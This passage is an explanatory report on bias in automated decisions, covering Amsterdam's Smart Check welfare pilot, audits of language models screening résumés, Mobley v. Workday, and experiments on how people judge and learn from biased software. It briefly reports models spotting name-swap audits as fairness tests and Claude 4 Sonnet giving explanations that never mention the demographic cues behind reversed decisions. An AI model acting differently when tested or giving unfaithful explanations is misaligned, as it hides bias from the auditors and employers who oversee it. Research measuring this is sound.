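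The caseworkers' role affects what the pilot could prove. If they judged every application independently, the city could compare their decisions with the model's on the same people. If they didn't, it could only compare the model's results with those from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. Lighthouse Reports says they didn't, and that a direct comparison was no longer possible. According to the register, enforcement staff could reject a flag, and other staff could still refer an application that the model had passed. Neither check amounts to an independent judgment of every application.

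Lighthouse Reports has the better evidence on performance because it analysed counts of correct and incorrect flags supplied by the city. But the city ran the calculations itself for privacy reasons, and when it repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the original results. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, while the journalists report that bias had returned. All the accounts that cover the outcome agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

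### Why the bias changed direction

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. Suppose, for illustration, that half the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of real applications are. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, so the applicant's details have multiplied the even starting odds by 1.27. In real use, the starting odds are 7 to 93, and multiplying them by 1.27 gives about 9 to 93, a chance of roughly 9%. To investigate only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold near 0.94.

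This is rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true share. It still shows how a difference between training cases and real applications can produce too many investigations. The city could have raised the threshold fairly easily, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias now ran against women and Dutch nationals.

Reweighting may have overcorrected. For example, if it shifted the balance between two groups by enough to cancel a gap of 10 percentage points in the test data, but the unweighted model would have produced a gap of only 4 points in summer 2023, the result would be a gap of 6 points in the other direction. Overcorrection would fit the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It fits the reversal between men and women less well because the city did not reweight by sex, although changing how much the inputs count can still affect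 women and men differently.

The applicants may also have changed. The city had tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, so any effect of the difference between past investigations and ordinary applications could already have appeared in that test. A further shift would have to come from something that changed between those applications and the pilot, such as who applied for welfare or how staff judged them.

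Staff judgement is a problem for the bias measurements as well as for the training data. A flag counts as wrong when officials decide that the application did not need investigating. If officials were more lenient towards women and Dutch nationals, more of the flags on those groups would count as wrong, and the screening would appear biased against them. Both the pilot and the caseworkers' own flags showed a bias against these groups. This could be because the same lenient officials judged both sets of flags, or because the model and the caseworkers really did flag these groups too often. Neither the city nor the journalists tested which explanation was correct.

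Chance could account for part of the result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. If the model had the same true error rate for both sexes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. If the observed rates were 20% and 24.4%, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The reversal by nationality makes chance less likely to explain all the results, but any one figure should still be interpreted cautiously.

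The reversal by nationality seems most likely to have come from overcorrection, and the extra investigations from the low threshold. The reversal between men and women is harder to explain. More data would have helped, and de Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

### Stopping the pilot

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

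The safeguards arguably worked. Amsterdam measured bias before and during the pilot, let outsiders examine the model, and stopped within months when the results were bad, whereas the childcare-benefits scandal had gone on for years. Real applicants were still wrongly flagged during the pilot, but the safeguards probably kept their number small.

The Participation Council and de Zwart thought the project should never have got that far, whatever the pilot's results. They argued that even a perfectly fair model would have meant processing every applicant's data to find a small number of fraudulent applications, and suspecting people because of how others had behaved in the past. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. City council members first heard of the pilot in the month it was due to start, after years of development,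 and Elisabeth IJmker, a member from the Green Party, felt that they were being informed rather than consulted.

These objections are about whether to screen everyone in order to catch a few. That is a political choice, which the error rates from the bias tests can inform but not settle. The city would have done better to make that choice in 2019, before spending years on the details.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that ending the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own tests had found to be biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people should hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet did not dispute that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so.

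Berkers and Chen are right that the city applied an uneven standard. It demanded certainty that the model did not discriminate, but kept using a caseworker process that had failed the same kind of test. Some caution about a new system is justified, since a flaw in it affects every application, as at St George's. But that only justifies keeping caseworkers while the city fixes their process. The pilot produced no evidence that the model was any fairer than the caseworkers.

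### Checks on caseworkers and later policy

Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process. By June 2025, the city had postponed it several times, according to Guo and colleagues. It does not appear to have been published since.

In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, an undated draft letter to the council, apparently from 2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. A second employee already checks each decision on an application. The letter also announced a pilot in which staff would keep investigating suspicious cases but would check others at random, to see whether bias was affecting their choices.

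Random checks help with selective labels because they include people nobody suspected, but comparing groups usefully takes a large number of checks. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, 500 random checks would find about 15 fraudulent applications, which is too few. Random checks also mean checking people without any reason for suspicion, which the city had hoped to do less often. There seem to be no published results.

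Weerts interviewed 14 data specialists in and around the Dutch public sector, and all of them compared how often their systems selected people from different groups and, where possible, how often the systems made mistakes. Weerts concludes that such measures can never replace a court's assessment of discrimination, which also considers whether the aim is legitimate and the method proportionate. More than thirty organisations are helping to draw up a national technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms. Bodaar has ruled out using AI again to evaluate Amsterdam's welfare applicants. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats almost all groups more equally than staff do.

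The rules on enforcement have also become milder. *Dienstverlening door bestuursorgaan met de menselijke maat* describes a national policy that starts from trust, so that mistakes do not lead directly to punishment, while deliberate abuse still does. Amsterdam had already changed its own definition in the *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024). A recipient now breaches the duty to provide information only by deliberately withholding it in order to misuse the benefit. If the city tried again, it could not simply reuse the old investigations as training data, because some of the people who broke the old rules would not have broken the current ones.

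## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer can screen applicants with a large language model without using any past cases, whereas Amsterdam needed about 3,400 of its own past investigations to train Smart Check. The employer gives the model a short instruction, a job posting and a résumé, and asks whether to interview the applicant. Amazon's engineers could have searched the company's old applications for signs of bias, but an employer that buys a language model doesn't see the broad range of text or the later training that shaped the model's tendencies.

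### How a language model judges a résumé

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Most of that text has nothing to do with hiring, but it reflects the associations of the people who wrote it. In a second stage, usually called alignment, developers train the model on selected examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies. Neither stage requires records of whom employers hired.

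When an employer asks the model for a yes or no, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Suppose it gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49% for one applicant, and the software always takes the more likely word, so the applicant gets an interview. If a different name on the same résumé lowered "yes" by two points, the answer would become "no". As at St George's, a small bias changes only close decisions.

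An employer can also ask the model for a score out of five or a ranking. Some systems instead use an embedding model to turn the job posting and each résumé into a list of numbers, then rank the résumés by how closely their numbers match the posting's.

### Audits published in 2026

Some of the newest models that researchers have studied show little sign of favouring anyone by race or gender, at least in simple tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put each of 12 invented résumés under 40 names that suggest a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the applications, decided whom to shortlist and ranked candidates in groups of four. The researchers ran similar tests for loans and emergency care. None of the 36 differences they had planned to test was statistically significant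 after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the main gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points.

The order in which candidates appeared affected their rankings about as much as any other factor. Being first in a group of four gained a candidate roughly a tenth of a place. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the data are not enough to establish that it was larger.

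Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual kind of audit, which compares résumés that are identical except for the names. The models ranked these candidates equal every time, but when asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed. The ties therefore don't prove either fairness or a hidden preference. The useful rankings came from groups with résumés of varying quality, where the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

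Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model decided separately whether to give each candidate a phone interview.

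A pair shows a preference only when its two candidates receive different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. Most newer models favoured Black candidates or neither group. The table shows five of the fourteen models, and positive numbers mean that the gap favours White or male candidates.

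| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The racial gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is close to the one among human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to American employers. A single model from 2023 is weak evidence that early models copied employers' prejudice and that developers then overcorrected.

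Another early audit fits the pattern. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes how Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three embedding models in 2024 to rank résumés under different names for various jobs. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Embedding models work differently from the ones Gao and colleagues tested, so the type of model, as well as its age, may explain the contrast.

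### What alignment changed

Developers sometimes publish a model both before and after alignment, so researchers can see what alignment changes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten such pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. They generated candidates with known qualifications and explicitly stated each one's sex, race and any disability. The first two columns below are derived from their estimates for the ten pairs, and the last comes from earlier experiments with human employers. Each figure shows how much more or less often the first group succeeds than equally qualified members of the second.

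| | Models before alignment | Models after alignment | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Alignment apparently created most of the advantage for women and Black candidates. The result for disability is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that alignment increased the disability penalty by 152%. But the models barely distinguished good candidates from bad ones before alignment, which raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to those weights, the disability penalty therefore shrank, while the advantages for women and Black candidates grew.

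The reason disabled candidates fared worst is uncertain. Wang and colleagues examined the published alignment data for one family of models, Olmo 3, and found that examples supporting equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This shortage is a plausible cause, but they did not test it by retraining a model on more balanced data.

Wang and colleagues found much larger preferences than Vohra and Ravikiran did. One possible reason is that the two studies tested different models. Another is that Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and sex, while Vohra and Ravikiran indicated them only through names.

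Results also depend on what the employer asks the model for. Keita and colleagues gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asked for a salary estimate. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with words such as "technical" and the women with words such as "understanding". When they used the same wording for both and had the models act as an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models. A firm's software could therefore recommend women for interview slightly more often than men and also suggest paying them less.

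### Realistic details and anti-bias instructions

Most of these tests used short, plain prompts, but a real employer would probably describe itself and the kind of person it wants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding such details can lead models to show a bias that did not appear in simpler tests.

The researchers used real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. With simple prompts, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and White candidates were nearly equal. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and text about company culture from its careers page. With the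 same instructions, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of the older pattern. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same after that language was removed. Text from General Motors and Palantir had similar effects.

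Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where changing the demographic signals on a résumé reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its explanation never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who checked the explanations would have found no sign of bias.

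Karvonen and Marks had more success with a correction inside the model. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these numbers for examples with Black-associated names and for examples with White-associated names. The line between the two averages gives a direction that roughly tracks race. They then moved every point to the middle along that direction:

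corrected point = point − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose examples with White names average 4 along the direction and those with Black names average 2, so the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.5 moves down to 3, and one at 1.5 moves up to 3. The two résumés then no longer differ along this direction, and their values along any direction at right angles to it stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

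The correction brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in all four open models the researchers tested, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, although they had derived the direction from other examples. Deleting words from a résumé can't easily achieve this. The correction also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point in two models but by 3.7 points in the worst case. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models generally don't have.

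The 2025 results also limit the conclusions that the newer audits support. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models with minimal prompts, so those models might still become biased when an employer adds its own description and criteria.

### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still apply it in a task that never mentions it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people between explicit bias, which someone would admit to, and implicit bias, which appears in quick associations.

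Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models, including GPT-4. On questions that lacked the information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each word. If a model matches Julia with wedding words 3 times out of 7, and Ben with office words 6 times out of 7, its score is

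3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29,

where 0 means no stereotype and 1 a complete one. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared.

The associations also affected decisions. When GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate and then had to match them with an executive job and a secretarial one, it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the study, reports that the bias was weaker when GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time. Matching two people with two unequal jobs forces a model to give one of them the better job, while a model that judges them separately can approve both.

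One explanation is that alignment trains a model to reject openly prejudiced statements but leaves many of the associations from pre-training in place. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this in Llama 3. Alignment reduced the model's agreement with explicit racial stereotypes from 50% to 8%. But in word-matching tasks, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64% to 91%, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

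The aligned model seemed to process "black" and "white" as colours, so it did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. To test this, the researchers copied the model's internal numbers for the two words from a prompt clearly about race into the word-matching tasks. In a smaller version of Llama 3, stereotyped answers fell from 97% to 71%. Strengthening the model's representation of race therefore reduced this bias, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced a different bias by making race harder to detect.

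When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", only 38.5% of the answers were stereotyped, fewer than expected by chance. This may help explain why audits that put names on résumés often find a preference for Black candidates while word tests find the reverse. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 tended to match people with Black names to lower-status jobs in the study by Bai and colleagues.

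Newer models often reason before they answer, which reduces implicit bias in some of them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. An employer can't assume that a reasoning model is less biased without testing the one it uses.

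### When the vendor changes the model

The result of such a test may soon go out of date. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024 and almost nothing in 2026. A firm that upgraded in 2024 but relied on an audit of the 2023 model would have been wrong about which group its software favoured.

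In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured bias over time in models that decided whether to invest in start-ups. The pitches differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth still had the same name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. The replacement models favoured the same founders by different amounts, and one did so by being more likely to invest in them rather than by giving them more money.

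Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it runs a model but keeps the name, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less notice than promised in both cases Facchini could check. The study covers investment, not hiring, but an employer that rents a model from the same providers faces the same problem. The employer could avoid these changes by running an open model on its own computers, or at least detect them by recording the model version behind each decision and regularly rerunning a fixed set of test résumés.

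Here the applicants, the job and the employer's instruction can all stay the same while the model changes. The distribution shift in the Veterans score came instead from a change in the patients, with the formula fixed.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American lawsuit over AI screening concerns Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected for every one.

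Mobley alleges that the tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he argues Workday is liable as an agent of the employers, not as his prospective employer. The court allowed the case to continue in July 2024.

In May 2025 the federal court in San Francisco provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective action on the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard of proof at this stage. Under the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday could later present evidence that the members' situations differed too much and ask the court to break up the group.

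Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims. They include claims under California law, which the judge allowed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Gao and colleagues describe the claims as covering Black applicants, women and older workers. These rulings decide which claims can proceed, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

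Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings Workday made on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes proposed nationwide classes of applicants, which it says would include millions of people, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

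Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which features to turn on and how to set them up. If so, there may be no single practice whose effects a court could measure across all applicants. The plaintiffs' case depends on such a practice existing, and in 2025 the court provisionally accepted that the use of Workday's recommendation system could be one.

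The hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, the members would have to sue individually, and many would probably give up. That would leave open whether Workday's tools treat older applicants worse. The audits of general language models don't settle this either, because none of them tested Workday's features.

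### Audit laws and the question of intent

In the United States, an employer can be liable for disparate impact even if it did not intend to discriminate, though it can defend itself, for instance by showing that the job requires the policy. Intent matters for the other kind of claim, disparate treatment. Federal support for challenges to hiring software has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on AI and disparate impact, but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government.

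Some states have added their own rules. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but adds that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. Employers can rely on each bias audit for up to a year. Facchini found no provider that promised a year's notice of changes, so an employer could hold a valid audit of a model that no longer exists.

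The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems include a compliance assessment and monitoring after they reach the market, which should suit changing models better than a yearly audit. European discrimination law also covers indirect discrimination, which does not depend on intent. The French ruling on Facebook's job ads concerned indirect discrimination.

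Monitoring works only if someone notices when the model changes. Facchini argues that the provider should have to announce such changes and identify the model version in every response, because the employer is accountable for the decisions but often can't tell when the model has changed.

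## What people believe about automated judgement, and what they learn from it

An employer that assumes software is neutral has little reason to test it or to ask the vendor whether the model has changed. Psychologists have studied this assumption, usually by describing the same discrimination to two groups and attributing it to software for one group and to a person for the other. Participants often judge the software less harshly, though this doesn't show that they think it is neutral.

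### The same discrimination by software and by a person

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based the experiments in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* on Amazon's résumé project. Participants read about a technology firm that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women fewer stars than men. Some read that a self-learning algorithm awarded the stars, others that a human-resources specialist did. All of them then rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. The first three rows below come from an experiment with 230 Americans and the last from one with 770.

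| | Algorithm | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| The screener was objective | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| The screener was prejudiced | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| I am outraged | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

These people did not think the algorithm was neutral. They had just read that an outside audit attributed the discrimination to it, and most agreed. Even on objectivity, they rated it only in the middle of the scale, though that was twice the rating they gave the person.

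The difference in outrage is probably real but modest. It was not statistically significant among the first 240 people recruited, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. They also ran five other versions, covering race, age and gender. The effect ranged from 0.80 in the smallest sample, of 122 people, to 0.26 in the largest, a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in Britain.

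People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and most of the difference seems to come from what they assume about motives. In another experiment, some participants learned who had programmed the algorithm. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.85 when a person discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. It was 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, but only 4.96 when the company was run by women and had equal pay. The harm to applicants was the same in every case. An organisation with a good reputation can therefore expect a milder reaction when its software discriminates, and perhaps less pressure to fix it.

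People still place some blame on the organisation. Before hearing about any discrimination, they were angrier at a firm that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a specialist (24 against 11 out of 100). Afterwards, the difference was no longer significant (65 against 60). But participants in a further experiment were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

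Knowing about the technology did not remove the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, outrage was 6.16 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.60 for a person, and the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI. This was the only main experiment that the researchers had not registered in advance, and a quarter of the people who completed it failed an attention check and were excluded.

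In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) also found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, were less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased if an algorithm had produced it. They explain this leniency differently, arguing that people expect an algorithm to apply its rules regardless of whom it is judging. St George's program applied one rule to everyone and still penalised foreign names. But someone who mistakes this consistency for fairness may conclude that the groups themselves differ. Bonezzi and Ostinelli report that the belief led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against possible discrimination.

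### When people suspect the software more

Other experiments found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. Yochanan Bigman, who led the outrage studies, also worked on *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. This work was a conference poster, and its abstract does not explain why the result reversed. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions with over 600 participants, people thought an officer's decision was equally unbiased with or without an algorithm. They cared more about whether the decision turned out well.

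Some of the disagreement may come from what people compare AI with. For the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic*, researchers asked people how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters. Those who answered the question about humans first viewed AI more favourably. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants detected more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in their own, and were more willing to correct those attributed to the algorithm. A firm might use this by showing recruiters the pattern in their past choices as if it were a program's output.

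Most participants in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* expected AI to be more impartial than people but still preferred people to make the decisions. In *OK Computer*, workers thought a human recruiter would give more weight to personal characteristics and an algorithm more weight to performance, even though both received the same information. Workers who had performed well preferred the algorithm.

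The belief that AI is fairer than people matters most after a rejection. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from AI rather than a person. If rejected applicants react this way outside experiments, fewer will complain, and employers will hear less about biased software than about biased managers.

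### Beliefs among builders and buyers

The people who build or buy these systems may believe that data are objective, that a system without access to sex or race cannot discriminate, or that a system will correct its own mistakes as it learns. These beliefs would explain a lot about the earlier cases, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence that practitioners hold them.

Researchers have said that engineers believe data are objective more often than they have measured whether engineers do. In *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making*, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) say a principal tenet of data science is that data contain enough information about the state of the world. They infer this from published papers and from failures such as COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In their view, its engineers did not properly account for bias in arrest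 records. They may be right about COMPAS, but engineers who distrust their data can make the same mistake if they lack better data or the time to look for it.

The best-known study of industry teams, by contrast, suggests that the practitioners it covered did not assume data were objective. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. The practitioners usually saw their training data as the most important place to intervene, whereas academic research at the time concentrated on correcting models. This finding may not hold more widely or today, because people who agree to discuss fairness are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, and the study is seven years old in a fast-changing field.

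Lack of time may matter more than mistaken beliefs. For *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector*, Beresford (2023) interviewed people working on a Finnish government project and data staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the welfare system. She also held workshops at the Department. She concludes that pressure for quick results leads teams to put technical deliverables ahead of slower thinking about bias. The staff also had to imagine what the public would consider fair, because nobody had consulted the public. Training staff to distrust data would not solve either problem.

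The claim that removing sensitive fields is enough appears mostly in marketing, such as PredPol's assurance about civil rights. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) examines similar claims by companies that sell AI hiring tools and promise to strip race and gender out of assessments. Drage and Mackereth object that race and gender are not separate attributes that can be deleted, because they also shape what employers regard as a good candidate. We can infer from these claims what vendors expected customers to find convincing, but the vendors may not have believed them, and the customers may have bought the tools to save time.

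Experiments on such systems can suggest to participants that an algorithm is fair if it ignores personal traits. Northeastern University describes a study in which researchers told some participants that a hiring algorithm was blind to race, gender and age, and that this ensured equal treatment. Their reactions can't show whether they would have reached that conclusion themselves. Leaving out a field also doesn't prove that designers think the omission is enough to prevent bias, since Amsterdam's designers left out gender and nationality but still tested for it.

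We have the least evidence that people believe a system will correct itself. Bigman and colleagues called their fictional algorithm "self-learning", but did not compare it with one that never learned. The closest result comes from *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), in which 716 people judged a biased hiring algorithm. Explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change their views. They may have already known this, or not seen why it mattered. Either way, the result does not show whether they expected further learning to remove the bias.

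Employers can now ask a language model for advice about buying AI, but this is a poor way to check these beliefs. The models tested in *BiasLab* (2026) uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and the paper warns organisations against relying on a model's assessment of whether to adopt it.

### How a small bias grew in the laboratory

Using software can change people's own judgement, whatever they believed about it at first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

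An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of 300 new sets as "more sad". The same model trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the extra bias came from learning from people's answers.

Those answers were noisy, matching the truth only 63% of the time. To test whether the noise mattered, the researchers replaced them with artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3% tilt towards "sad", the model reproduced that tilt. When the labels were random but 53% were "sad", the model answered "sad" every time.

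That was the best way to match the random labels. If nothing in a picture predicts its label, always answering "sad" will match 53% of them. Answering "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.50, or 50%.

A model trained to match labels will therefore exaggerate a small bias in them when it has little else to learn from. Here the labels were inconsistent human judgements, and nobody checked them against anything else. The screeners in Cowgill's hiring study were also inconsistent, but this helped the system because interviews then tested their choices.

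### How the users changed

Another 50 people first did the face task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets of faces with the model. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

Participants also learned the model's bias and applied it in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that set. These initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time across the whole session and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks.

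To compare this with human influence, the researchers replaced the model with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, about as often as the first group. New participants who were paired with them changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements and did not become significantly more biased.

The human partners were much less biased than the model, though, so this comparison alone can't show that people trust software more. Glickman and Sharot separated the two explanations by mislabelling the partner for two more groups.

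| Who gave the partner's answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Model | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | 51.5% on average | no significant trend |

The same model had roughly half the effect when participants thought it was a person, so both the stronger bias in its answers and the AI label contributed.

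Accurate software improved people's judgement in the same way. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 before. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up experiments, both changes grew with longer use. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. Asking users whether software has biased them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

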